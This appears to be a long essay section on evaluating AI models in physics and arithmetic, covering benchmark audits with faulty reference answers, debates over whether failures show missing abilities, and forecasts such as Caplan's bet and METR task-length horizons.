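CMT-Benchmark gives the clearest comparison. Only one question was removed, and the same language model marked the answers before and after the corrections, so the rise from 61.0% to 87.2% comes almost entirely from better questions and reference answers. This is strong evidence that the original scores were far too low, although the exact corrected scores are less certain.

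### The mistakes that remained

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed at least three of its four attempts on 45 of the 462 questions, including 19 from Humanity's Last Exam. Ansari and colleagues found several patterns in these failures.

Sometimes the model did the physics correctly but answered a related question instead of the one asked. One problem asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three vacuum diagrams, drawings that physicists use to organise calculations about empty space. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals, giving about 0.09 instead of 192. Calculations usually need the reciprocals because physicists divide each diagram by its symmetry factor. The person who set the UGPhysics question about damping made a similar mistake. In all four attempts at another problem, about light from a sodium lamp passing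 through two slits, the model used a wavelength that it had been told to leave out.

The model also overlooked cases that a question allowed. One CMT-Benchmark question is about a system in which electrons hop between sites at a rate t, and it explicitly allows t to be zero. Electrons that can't hop can still form pairs, but they can't carry a current, so the system is not a superconductor when t is zero. The model accepted the claim that the system is a superconductor in all four attempts. In its attempts at a CritPt problem about particles responding to light, the model ignored the complex phase of certain quantities. It stated in one attempt that they were real numbers, though the problem didn't specify this.

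A third kind of failure came from applying a correct principle where it did not hold. When a projectile explodes in mid-air, the centre of mass of the fragments continues along the original path as long as all of them are still flying. All four attempts at one problem applied this rule to the fragments' landing places. But the ground can stop one fragment while the others are still moving, so the landing places don't describe the system at any single moment. In another problem, three attempts took a minus sign from a paper that had calculated a slightly different quantity.

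Majority voting wouldn't have corrected the errors in any of these examples, because most or all of the attempts went wrong in the same way. A calculator wouldn't have helped either, because the errors were not in the arithmetic. GPT-5.6 Sol already had tools on the three expert-written sets.

### Fifty unpublished problems

A month after the Yale audit, another team released a test with many of these faults in mind. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research-level problems collected from specialists in areas from fluid flow to black holes. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day. As far as the team knew, none of the answers was public, although some contributors had used AI tools to work them out.

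To avoid cases like the rope problem, the team asked for numbers instead of formulas and gave the agents values for every quantity, including some irrelevant ones. P/(3√6) and √6P/18 look different, but if P is 1 newton, both give 0.136 newtons. The team later found that it hadn't fully specified the conventions in two questions, and had to allow more than one answer.

Each agent (a language model with software that lets it use tools) attempted the full set once with web search and once without. It could write and run programs both times.

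| Agent's model | Right with web search | Right without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of 50 problems correctly (98%), at a cost of less than three dollars per problem. The 98% is only approximate because it comes from a single run. An agent that solves 95% of such problems would get at least 49 out of 50 right about 28% of the time.

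With web search, GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The problem asked for the equation that produced a given curve. The intended solution relies on a loose reading of the question, and Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, calls the problem "something of a trick question". Without web search, GPT-6 Astra failed three more problems, two of which it wrongly rejected as impossible.

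At first GPT-6 Astra appeared to have solved just under 90% of the problems. According to Kagan-Kans, the team showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, and it replied that the errors were in the solutions. The specialists checked and agreed in every case. About one in ten of the original reference answers was therefore wrong, even though experts had prepared the set with great care. The correction was again one-sided, because the specialists rechecked only the answers that differed from GPT-6 Astra's. An expert and the model are unlikely, though, to arrive at the same wrong number independently.

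The problems were new but mostly used existing methods. Contributors often took a calculation from a recent paper and changed some of its conditions. One problem adapted a published black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four. With web search, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 found the paper's five-dimensional formulas and used them unchanged, another case of applying a valid result outside its scope. On a different problem, Claude Opus 5.5 made a related error when it took starting values from a paper instead of from the question. It didn't make this error without web search.

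Accuracy changed little when the models had no web search, even on problems that depend on detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of that literature. TheoPhysEval is therefore good evidence that the best agents can adapt known techniques accurately, but much weaker evidence about whether they can invent new ones.

### Two benchmarks with lower scores

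Two other physics benchmarks from 2026 report lower scores. Neither has had an audit like the one at Yale.

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 63 problems that require deriving a published result and 43 that require working out what follows when a condition in a published paper is changed. Most problems have four or five parts, and a solution counts as complete only if every part is right. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 68.3% of the derivation problems. It completed 74.4% of the changed-condition problems without tools and 79.1% with them.

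The strict rule explains some of the gap between these scores and those on TheoPhysEval. In the published results, GPT-5.6 Sol got 88.3% of the parts right. Of the 31 parts it got wrong, 20 had incomplete or unsupported answers, for example because the model gave a result without the derivation the question asked for. A marker who compared only final answers might have accepted some of these.

PHYRD also measures what tools can fix. Zhang and colleagues compared 209 pairs of answers from five models to the problems with changed conditions. With tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, but conceptual errors went from 70 to 75. The two settings also differed in how much reasoning the models could do, so tools may not account for the whole drop. The result still fits the early tests of GPT-4 with plug-ins, where most failures remained even with exact arithmetic.

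*PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. The benchmark has 11,586 Olympiad-level problems with diagrams. The best model, Grok 4.2, got 33.7% of the answers right, while students who had won first prizes got 48.5%. Three language models marked the answers, and the team compared their marks with those of human experts on 800 responses, which is more checking than many benchmarks get. But this comparison tests only the marker, and most of the faults in the Yale audit were in the questions and reference answers.

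Some of the PhysElite results look odd. OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model that did not see the diagrams, scored 26.2%, higher than GPT-5.2 with 24.0% and Gemini 3 Pro with 21.8%. Gemini 3 Pro had been almost perfect on University College London's diagram questions. Olympiad problems are harder, but that can't explain why a model that saw no diagrams did better than one that did. Weighted by the number of questions in each subject, Grok 4.2's five subject scores average 31.6% instead of 33.7%. In the comparison with students, the questions came from the practice materials of 15 prize-winning students, and the human score came from 15 prize-winning students "drawing on their usual training records". If these were the same people, they may have seen many of the problems before.

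### Open problems, with models as judges

The tests so far used problems with known answers. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 82 problems that the research literature had left unsolved, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics. The physics problems are highly mathematical because the team wanted solutions that a reader could check step by step. Each model had up to 12 hours per problem and no web access.

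GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, solving 14.0% of the problems. If its solutions are right, it solved about a dozen problems that the literature had left open, so the score is low only by the standards of an examination. One of these problems concerns Linus Pauling's formula for estimating the number of ways to put arrows on the links of a network so that as many point into each junction as out. The task is to determine whether the formula's error vanishes as the number of links at each junction grows. Other models' proofs either restricted the size of the network or left a necessary step unproved. GPT-6 Astra gave a proof that the error vanishes for networks of any size, and all the judges accepted it.

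But the judges were four other language models. They credited GPT-6 Astra with 15, 13, 9 and 9 solutions, and agreed on only eight, seven of them in physics. The 15 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also an OpenAI model. It gave both OpenAI models their highest totals and every other company's model its lowest, which could reflect bias or better detection of flawed proofs. Li and colleagues say that independent experts need to review the solutions, and that the judges may share errors.

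A program that compares formulas tends to reject right answers, whereas a judge that reads a long argument may accept a wrong one. A check can also make the same mistake it is supposed to catch. In one OpenProblemBench problem, Kimi K3 tested its method against a separate brute-force count, and the two agreed because both used the same wrong convention.

Models that look for mistakes can also report errors that aren't there. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examined a claim that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The detailed checks covered 659 papers. When a computational astrophysicist looked at several of the supposed errors in papers he knew, he quickly found that Claude was mistaken. The first concerned a paper's statement that simulations matched observations, which he thought a little generous but supported by evidence. Andreas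 Karch, a physicist who wrote one of the wrong reference answers in TheoPhysEval, has had a better experience. He told Kagan-Kans that he now sends GPT-6 Astra one of his old papers a day, and that it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them. The difference may be that Karch can judge each objection himself.

### From set problems to research

Chandra and colleagues say that agents had not made major discoveries in physics by October 2026, despite their apparent skill at research-level calculations, and suggest some reasons for this.

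Chandra and colleagues argue that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research. A physicist first needs a theory, then a good question to ask of it, and then a way to turn that question into something a person or machine can calculate. TheoPhysEval's contributors had done all of this before an agent saw the problem. When a calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler one that is still interesting, and the team has found agents poor at this. They also think agents lack taste, because agents asked for new problems tend to dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. They present these views as impressions from their own work and conversations, and say they can't put them into numbers.

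The Yale team gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents of the kind that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics, and the agents didn't fully solve any of them. Sous describes agents drifting, making inconsistent choices and forgetting what they have already established during research projects. Schwartz got a publishable paper out of Claude, but he chose the problem, knew it was solvable and decided which checks to run.

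One apparent exception came later that October, when OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning it is mathematically well defined. Theories of this type describe every fundamental force except gravity. The proof is a major result in mathematics, but it doesn't change what physicists expect to observe. 4gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* explains that the theory Yang and Mills wrote down in 1954 would already satisfy any physicist, but mathematicians wanted more.

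虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reported on 4 December that AI had still not led a major physics discovery. It points to a problem in quantum gravity, the attempt to combine gravity with quantum theory, that better calculation can't solve. Physicists would need machines far beyond present technology to observe the effects they want to study, so an AI system could produce a consistent theory and nobody could tell whether it was true.

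Within these limits, agents already do a lot of the work physicists do. Kagan-Kans reports that Edward Witten and Juan Maldacena, two of the field's leading theorists, have credited AI models in recent papers. Another physicist used Claude Opus 5.5 to recreate, in 10 hours, the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation.

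## Whether the failures show a missing ability

Claude Opus 5.5 can recreate the core of a physics thesis, yet it still gets some 300-digit sums wrong. Critics have long argued from errors like these that language models do not understand mathematics. For multiplication, the argument runs as follows:

1. A system that understood multiplication would apply the rule correctly to numbers of any length.
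2. Language models become less accurate as the numbers get longer.
3. So language models do not understand multiplication.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. Tests have repeatedly confirmed the second, although Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors until the numbers had about ten digits.

### Marcus and MathGLM

In October 2023 someone told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that transformers can multiply, and pointed him to a paper as evidence. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, had trained a model called MathGLM on 50 million calculations. Most of the training used numbers of up to five digits, and a short final stage added 50,000 examples with up to 12. The table gives the share of calculations that the largest version and GPT-4 got right:

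| Digits | MathGLM, 2 billion parameters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.2% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 78.2% | 10.0% |
| 8 | 67.7% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 3.3% |
| 12 | 41.1% | 6.9% |

Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, thought these results came close to proving the opposite of the paper's title. A pocket calculator would score 100% in every row because it has a program for multiplication. MathGLM did best on numbers like those in its training data and worse on longer ones. In his view, it had generalised from similar examples without learning the abstract rule. He also gave no credit for near misses, because 47323 × 19223 has only one correct answer, 909,690,029.

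Marcus had raised this problem in the early 1990s, when he and Steven Pinker argued that children learn irregular past tenses from similar examples but form regular ones by an abstract rule, which the neural networks of the time could not learn. He thought that a hybrid system might well work but that language models on their own "remain stuck".

Marcus was right that the paper overstates its results, since it claims almost 100% accuracy on multi-digit arithmetic but reports results at 12 digits that contradict this. But he treats the table as a test of multiplication, when the calculations mixed several operations. On multiplication alone, the same model got 98.3% right at three digits, 94.9% at four and 89.9% at five. Accuracy still falls as the numbers get longer, and Marcus could fairly reply that anyone who knows the rule for multiplying doesn't need new practice at every length.

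The way MathGLM learned to multiply is a bigger problem for his conclusion. Its training examples broke long expressions into separate operations but gave each product in one step, so 1234 × 7809 was followed directly by 9636306. The examples never showed the steps of long multiplication, and the model had no room to write them. Bai's small network failed under similar conditions, then learned to multiply when its training included the steps. MathGLM is therefore good evidence that a network doesn't learn the rule from questions and answers alone, but weak evidence about models that learn from worked solutions.

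The near misses don't show whether an ability is missing either. In the main test, 99.71% of MathGLM's answers were within 1% of the correct value. A system that estimates from similar examples would make small errors, but so would a pupil who knows the rule and forgets a carry. For example, a pupil who wrote 909,680,029 for Marcus's product would be off by only about 0.001%.

### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

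The first premise is not true of people. Most adults know how to multiply, but few could multiply two 12-digit numbers in their heads. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does under particular conditions. This distinction, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965, explains why people who know their own language still misspeak and lose their way in long sentences.

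Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that we need to distinguish performance from competence when we compare people with machines. One of his examples is babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet in experiments they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

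Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing, when something else may have caused the failure. A student may fail to solve a problem mentally, for instance, but solve it at once with pen and paper. Written working helps a model in the same way. GPT-5 got most of Kreitner's products wrong with minimal reasoning but nearly all right with maximal reasoning, so the low score doesn't show that it had no way to multiply.

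Tests can also favour people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at handling sentences with several nested clauses. The people had instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had none. The models did as well as people or better when another researcher gave them a few examples. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related bias, "anthropofabulation", or judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Marcus compared MathGLM with a calculator, a standard no person could meet.

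Someone can always blame the test conditions, so to make this defence testable we have to remove the supposed obstacle and see whether the ability appears. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak. By the same reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures at multiplication are stronger evidence of a missing ability than MathGLM's, because Gemini got most products wrong even when it wrote long working.

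Some critics discount even right answers if a model reaches them differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism". They agree that a table of memorised sums would not amount to knowing how to add, because it would not help with new sums. But a general method would count as knowing how to add, even if it were very different from ours.

### How much a failure proves

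In July 2020 the writer Gwern (2020) reminded users of GPT-3 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," where sampling means having the model generate a reply. He reported that in the great majority of cases where GPT-3 seemed to fail, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

Changing the prompt can remove some of a model's errors and add others, as GPT-3's replies to nonsense questions show. When asked how many eyes the sun has, GPT-3 answered one. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a prompt that got it to reply "yo be real" to such questions. But when Davis tried a similar prompt, GPT-3 also gave that reply to some meaningful questions, and answered "I don't know" to several easy ones. The new prompt therefore did not show that GPT-3 could reliably tell sense from nonsense.

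Prompts can also affect arithmetic. *Language and Capabilities* found that when GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers without written working, it did better if it restated the question in its answer. But in the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, none of the other prompts they tried helped much, so bad wording probably didn't cause the errors. They also argue that the form of a prompt should not matter much to an intelligent system as long as the intent is clear.

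A failure is strong evidence only if a model with the ability would rarely fail the same test. Suppose we begin with even odds that a model has the ability, and that a model without it always fails. If a capable model passes with probability a, the chance that this model is capable after n independent failures is

(1 − a)^n / (1 + (1 − a)^n)

| Chance that a capable model passes | Chance the model is capable after 1 failure | After 5 failures |
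|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 47% | 37% |

A single failure is almost decisive evidence that a model lacks an ability if the test conditions are good, but even five failures leave the question open if the conditions are bad. Repeated failures are also rarely independent, so we may learn little more from five attempts with the same misleading prompt than from one.

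A correct answer does not always prove ability either, because a model can guess a true-or-false answer or repeat an answer from its training data, though it cannot guess a 20-digit product. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore concludes that passing one test does not establish a capacity, just as failing one does not disprove it. Gwern's rule is reliable only when guessing and copying are very unlikely.

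### An ability that a model cannot use reliably

A model may contain the right answer and still write a wrong one. Wen and colleagues trained probes that could recover the correct digit for about a third of the digits Qwen3-4B got wrong. This is not enough to show that the model has the ability to add. Millière and Rathkopf warn that information researchers find in a network can contribute little to what the network does.

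Small networks that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 + 5 is 2), provide clearer evidence that a model can have a working method and still make errors. These networks developed a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier continued to interfere with it until later in training.

Critics usually reply that an ability is of little use if it works only some of the time. A payroll clerk who gets a wrong total has no reason to care whether the model lacked the ability to add or something interfered with it. Marcus compares a language model's arithmetic to his own basketball free throws, some of which go in. He writes that a 70% success rate would be great for free throws but is terrible for multiplication. Bie and colleagues add that nobody can fully anticipate where today's models will fail, and that fixing weaknesses as they are found does not look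 like a viable way to build a reliable general-purpose system.

This is a good reason not to trust an unaided model with important sums, but not a reason to accept the first premise. In Marcus's own example, he knows how to shoot a free throw even though he often misses, so someone can know how to do something without doing it reliably. The rejoinder is also weaker when a model can use a calculator, since that makes it the kind of hybrid that Marcus thought might work. It is stronger in cases like Schwartz's physics paper, where a calculator could not have shown him that Claude had borrowed the wrong formula.

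### Changed names, numbers and clauses

Researchers can also look for a missing ability by changing details that should not matter. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems. They made 50 versions of each problem, with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models, which could write out their working.

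For 21 of the models, accuracy on the original questions was in the upper part of the range of their scores on the new versions, possibly because the originals had been in their training data. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o.

Accuracy also fell when the researchers added clauses to the problems. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off bills over $10, so the call costs $18. But the harder versions require more calculation, so lower accuracy on them does not by itself show a lack of reasoning.

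Adding irrelevant clauses to the problems caused the largest drops in accuracy, as much as 65% across the models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted five and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that models try to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

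Later work weakened the case. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* found gaps in the statistical analysis. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, then retested 20 of the open models on the versions with new names and numbers. Only eight showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not increase significantly. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

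Długosz and colleagues also found signs that the cause differed between models. The drop disappeared for Microsoft's phi-2 when it wrote a program instead of calculating the answer itself, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. The drop disappeared for Google's gemma-2b when the worked examples in the prompt listed the given quantities first. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. However, a drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, and all the retested models were small.

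*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested the irrelevant clauses on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. At first the models' accuracy fell about as much as in 2024, when GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. But many of the added clauses were ambiguous. In one, a later review had changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which could well affect the total. After GPT-5.5 removed every question whose added clause might affect the answer, 117 of the 945 questions remained, and on these accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

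GPT-4o's improvement must come from the questions rather than from progress in AI, because the version tested was from August 2024. But the filter may have made the test too easy, because a clause that misleads one language model may also look relevant to another. A second model kept about a third of the questions, and the drops on those were not statistically significant either.

Ambiguity is also a poor explanation for the errors on the kiwi problem, because nothing in the problem suggests that small kiwis don't count. Llama3-8B did no better even when Mirzadeh and colleagues gave it eight worked examples in which the right answer ignored an irrelevant clause. The 2024 results are therefore still reasonable evidence of a weakness in some small models of that time, but they provide little evidence about the best models of 2026.

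### Slips in sums and new proofs

The same kinds of systems now also prove theorems. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture in 2026, and Alpöge worked with Claude to find his Lean-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported. Nobody had proved either before, so the models can't simply have copied a proof from their training data.

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to achieve a novel goal. A valid proof of an open conjecture seems to meet that definition. If the models found the steps by matching patterns, then pattern matching can achieve what was supposed to require reasoning. The cycle double cover proof is the clearer example because Claude's contribution to the other proof is harder to separate from Alpöge's.

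The combination seems strange because, as Bie and colleagues point out, arithmetic and advanced mathematics are "strongly ordered" skills in people. Children learn to add years before they learn to prove anything, and build the later skills on the earlier ones. If a student handed in a brilliant proof but couldn't add, a teacher would suspect that someone else had written it. A language model doesn't learn these skills in that order, since it learns from school exercises and research papers together.

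Most proofs don't require adding 100-digit numbers. They do require many correct steps, but the proof checker Lean can reject a model's faulty attempts until one succeeds, whereas a sum given in a single reply has no outside check.

Even on easier tasks, what is harder for people is not always harder for models. Firestone noted in 2020 that systems which solved college-level mathematics could fail at 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. At Hull, GPT-4 got better marks in third-year physics than in first-year, and some models in *AI-rithmetic* added certain longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones. A model's failure at an easy task is therefore a poor guide to whether it can do a hard one. Likewise, a model's proof of a famous conjecture is no reason to trust its 300-digit sums.

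### Failures that would be strong evidence

A failure is strong evidence of a missing ability only if a capable model would almost certainly have passed the test. The model needs room to write out its working, and it should still fail on several attempts with different wordings. Someone also has to check the question and the reference answer, since most of the apparent failures in the Yale audit came from faulty questions or marking.

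Whether a model should have tools during a test depends on the ability being tested. A calculator would defeat the purpose of testing whether the network itself can multiply, but in a physics test it rules out arithmetic slips as an explanation for wrong answers. GPT-4's failures on Davis's problems, which it attempted with Wolfram Alpha, are therefore better evidence about its grasp of physics than arithmetic errors would be.

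Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that researchers trained to judge simple relations between shapes. The networks could learn to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. People find this easy, and they and the networks had the same two possible answers, "same" and "different". Firestone therefore thinks the failure reflects a real difference in ability.

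Among the recent physics results, GPT-5.6 Sol's mistake about the superconductor comes close to this standard. The model had tools, auditors had reviewed the question, and the model overlooked the same special case in all four attempts. But one question can't show how general the weakness is. Song and colleagues distinguish fundamental failures, which come from the design of language models and affect many tasks, from limitations in a particular domain. To show that this failure is fundamental, researchers would have to find the same kind of oversight in many unrelated problems.

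Even a well-supported finding applies only to the models researchers tested. Nearly every model up to early 2025 got the direction of the current wrong in University College London's wire-loop question, but by the end of that year the best models sometimes got it right.

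## What the failures say about when AI will match people

The wire-loop question shows how quickly a finding about models can go out of date. "Models fail at this" is an observation, whereas "models will still fail at this in five years" is a forecast, and the forecast needs an extra premise:

1. Models fail at this task now.
2. Whatever causes the failure will still be there in five years.
3. So models will still fail at the task in five years.

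People who argue from a failed examination often leave out the premise that the failure will last. That premise is plausible if we know the cause of the failure and can see that no likely change to the models, their training or their tools would remove it. LeCun tried to identify such a cause with his formula for the growth of errors, but the formula assumed that models never recover from a mistake. For most failures, nobody understands the cause well enough to say how long the failure will last. We can still look at how forecasts of this kind have turned out.

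### Caplan's bet

In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan made a $500 bet with Matthew Barnett, who studied trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI. Caplan estimated in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he thought that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. By 30 January 2029, an AI system of Barnett's choice will take Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each, and Caplan will mark them. Barnett wins if it gets an A or A− on at least five. Barnett wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets.

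About three months after ChatGPT nearly failed Caplan's midterm, GPT-4 took it and scored 73 out of 100. An A required 60, and only three students had done better. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029.

GPT-4 was better at recalling economists' views than at applying economics. It got full marks on two questions about what Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had written, but only 3 out of 10 on a question about licensing car mechanics. Licensing reduces the number of mechanics, so their wages rise if demand stays the same, but GPT-4 answered that wages might not rise.

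Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the exam had got into GPT-4's training data, but Aaronson's *On overexcitable children* reports that the data ended before the exam became public. Caplan then tried an exam from a brand-new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class. This time it also did well on a calculation. One question supposed that action against a pandemic would save 800,000 life-years but lower everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year. GPT-4 correctly worked out that the costs exceed the benefits once the population passes 80 million.

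The bet is still open because the results so far cover only two of the six midterms, and in 2023 Caplan gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. But his forecast of how fast models would improve was clearly wrong.

Caplan's starting point was more defensible than the result suggests, because most new technologies do disappoint. But a reader of his blog pointed out that someone who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time and miss every technology that matters. Forecasters have to adjust the base rate as evidence comes in. If we start with a 5% chance that AI is an exception, and a jump from D to A in three months is 20 times as likely for an exception as for other technologies, the jump raises that chance to 51%. Caplan did change his mind about the examinations, and he did so more publicly than many forecasters would have.

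### Landsburg's examination

In April 2023, Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a harder test, with nine questions from recent final exams in his second-year course, each worth 10 marks (*GPT-4 Fails Economics*, Landsburg, 2023). ChatGPT scored 0 out of 90 and GPT-4 scored 4. Landsburg concluded that his students could stop worrying that an AI program would overtake them "anytime soon".

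In one question, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price. Which should you buy if you like them equally and care about society's resources? The right answer is the apple, but GPT-4 chose the pear because monopolies are inefficient. Competition pushes the price of a pear down to the cost of producing one more, while the monopolist charges more for an apple than it costs to produce one more. If both sell for $1, the pear uses up $1 of resources and the apple uses less.

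Later models kept making this mistake for at least a year. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg's Economics Exam* (2024) describes Claude 3 Opus making it in March 2024 on a version with the fruits swapped. Claude eventually reached the right answer after several leading questions, but only someone who already knew the answer could have asked them. That August, Landsburg wrote in *What Aspiring Economists Aren't Being Taught* (2024) that the latest ChatGPT still could not solve the problem, while most of his students could. He added that almost nobody else could either, including many smart lawyers, accountants and scientists. Success on the question therefore depends at least as much on having taken his course as on being a person rather than a machine.

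Nobody seems to have published a later model's mark on the whole exam. A reader asked Landsburg to try reasoning models such as o1. A high mark now would prove little, though, because the questions, answers and marking have been on the web since 2023. A fair test would need new questions in the same style.

It would also need a check of the reference answers. One question asks how many of a town's 20 families will leave if its grocery shops merge into a monopoly. Landsburg's answer was four, based on a monopoly price of $4 a pound. He later corrected the price to $7.50 but did not change the rest of the answer. At $7.50, each family loses about $45 a month of benefit from its shopping. Even the keenest family would pay only $25 in rent, so all 20 should leave. The error did not affect GPT-4's mark, because its response was that there was too little information to answer.

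A failed exam shows what AI can't do at the time, but little about what it will be able to do later. When Barnett asked about the future in the comments, Landsburg replied that he was "pretty close to agnostic" about what AI would be able to do in 2028, but had learned a lot about what it could not do in 2023.

### Which predictions people remember

Caplan's story is famous partly because his forecast failed so fast, but several other forecasts in this field also failed within a few years. Kortemeyer thought in 2023 that AI would very probably remain unable to evaluate its own work, and Marcus thought that language models without other software would remain stuck at arithmetic. On the prediction market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of two people who had bet on slower progress admitted that his expected timelines "were simply too long".

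But a list of such cases is biased, partly because people enjoy retelling them and partly because of when predictions can be settled. A prediction that AI will not do something by 2029 can be proved wrong at any time before then, but it can't be proved right until 2029. So any sceptical prediction that has been settled well before its deadline must have failed. The opposite is true of optimistic predictions, which can be proved right early but can't be proved wrong until the deadline. A fairer record would use predictions whose deadlines have passed.

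AI progress in 2025 fell short of several optimistic forecasts. These forecasts use a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, of how long a task a model can finish, judged by the time a skilled person would need. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably good arguments for expecting models to complete eight-hour tasks half the time by then, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes at that success rate.

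*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, also missed on two counts. In the discussion below *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader noted that the scenario put the top score on a leading coding benchmark at 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. Another noted that its fastest curve had models completing four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year, and doubted that any model would come close. That reader was right, according to figures in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Late that year, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the length of tasks a model could complete 50% of the time, but at an 80% success rate it could handle only 27-minute tasks.

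The eight-hour result favoured the sceptics only briefly. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours at 50% success in February 2026, so the milestone arrived around six months late. This record is small and informal, but the sceptical predictions that held were about dates a few months away, while the ones that failed were about what AI would be unable to do for years.

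### How long a task models can finish

METR measures task length by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a large set of tasks and recording how long the successful attempts take. AI agents then try the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to each agent's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are by how long they take people, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

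METR gives no horizon for 99% success, which is closer to what many jobs require. Its curve is a logistic one on the logarithm of task length, so we can extend it from the two published points:

99% horizon = 50% horizon × (80% horizon / 50% horizon)^3.31

The exponent is ln 99 / ln 4, the ratio of the log-odds at 99% to those at 80%.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon implied by the curve |
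|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 35 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 7 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | about 1 h | 11 seconds |

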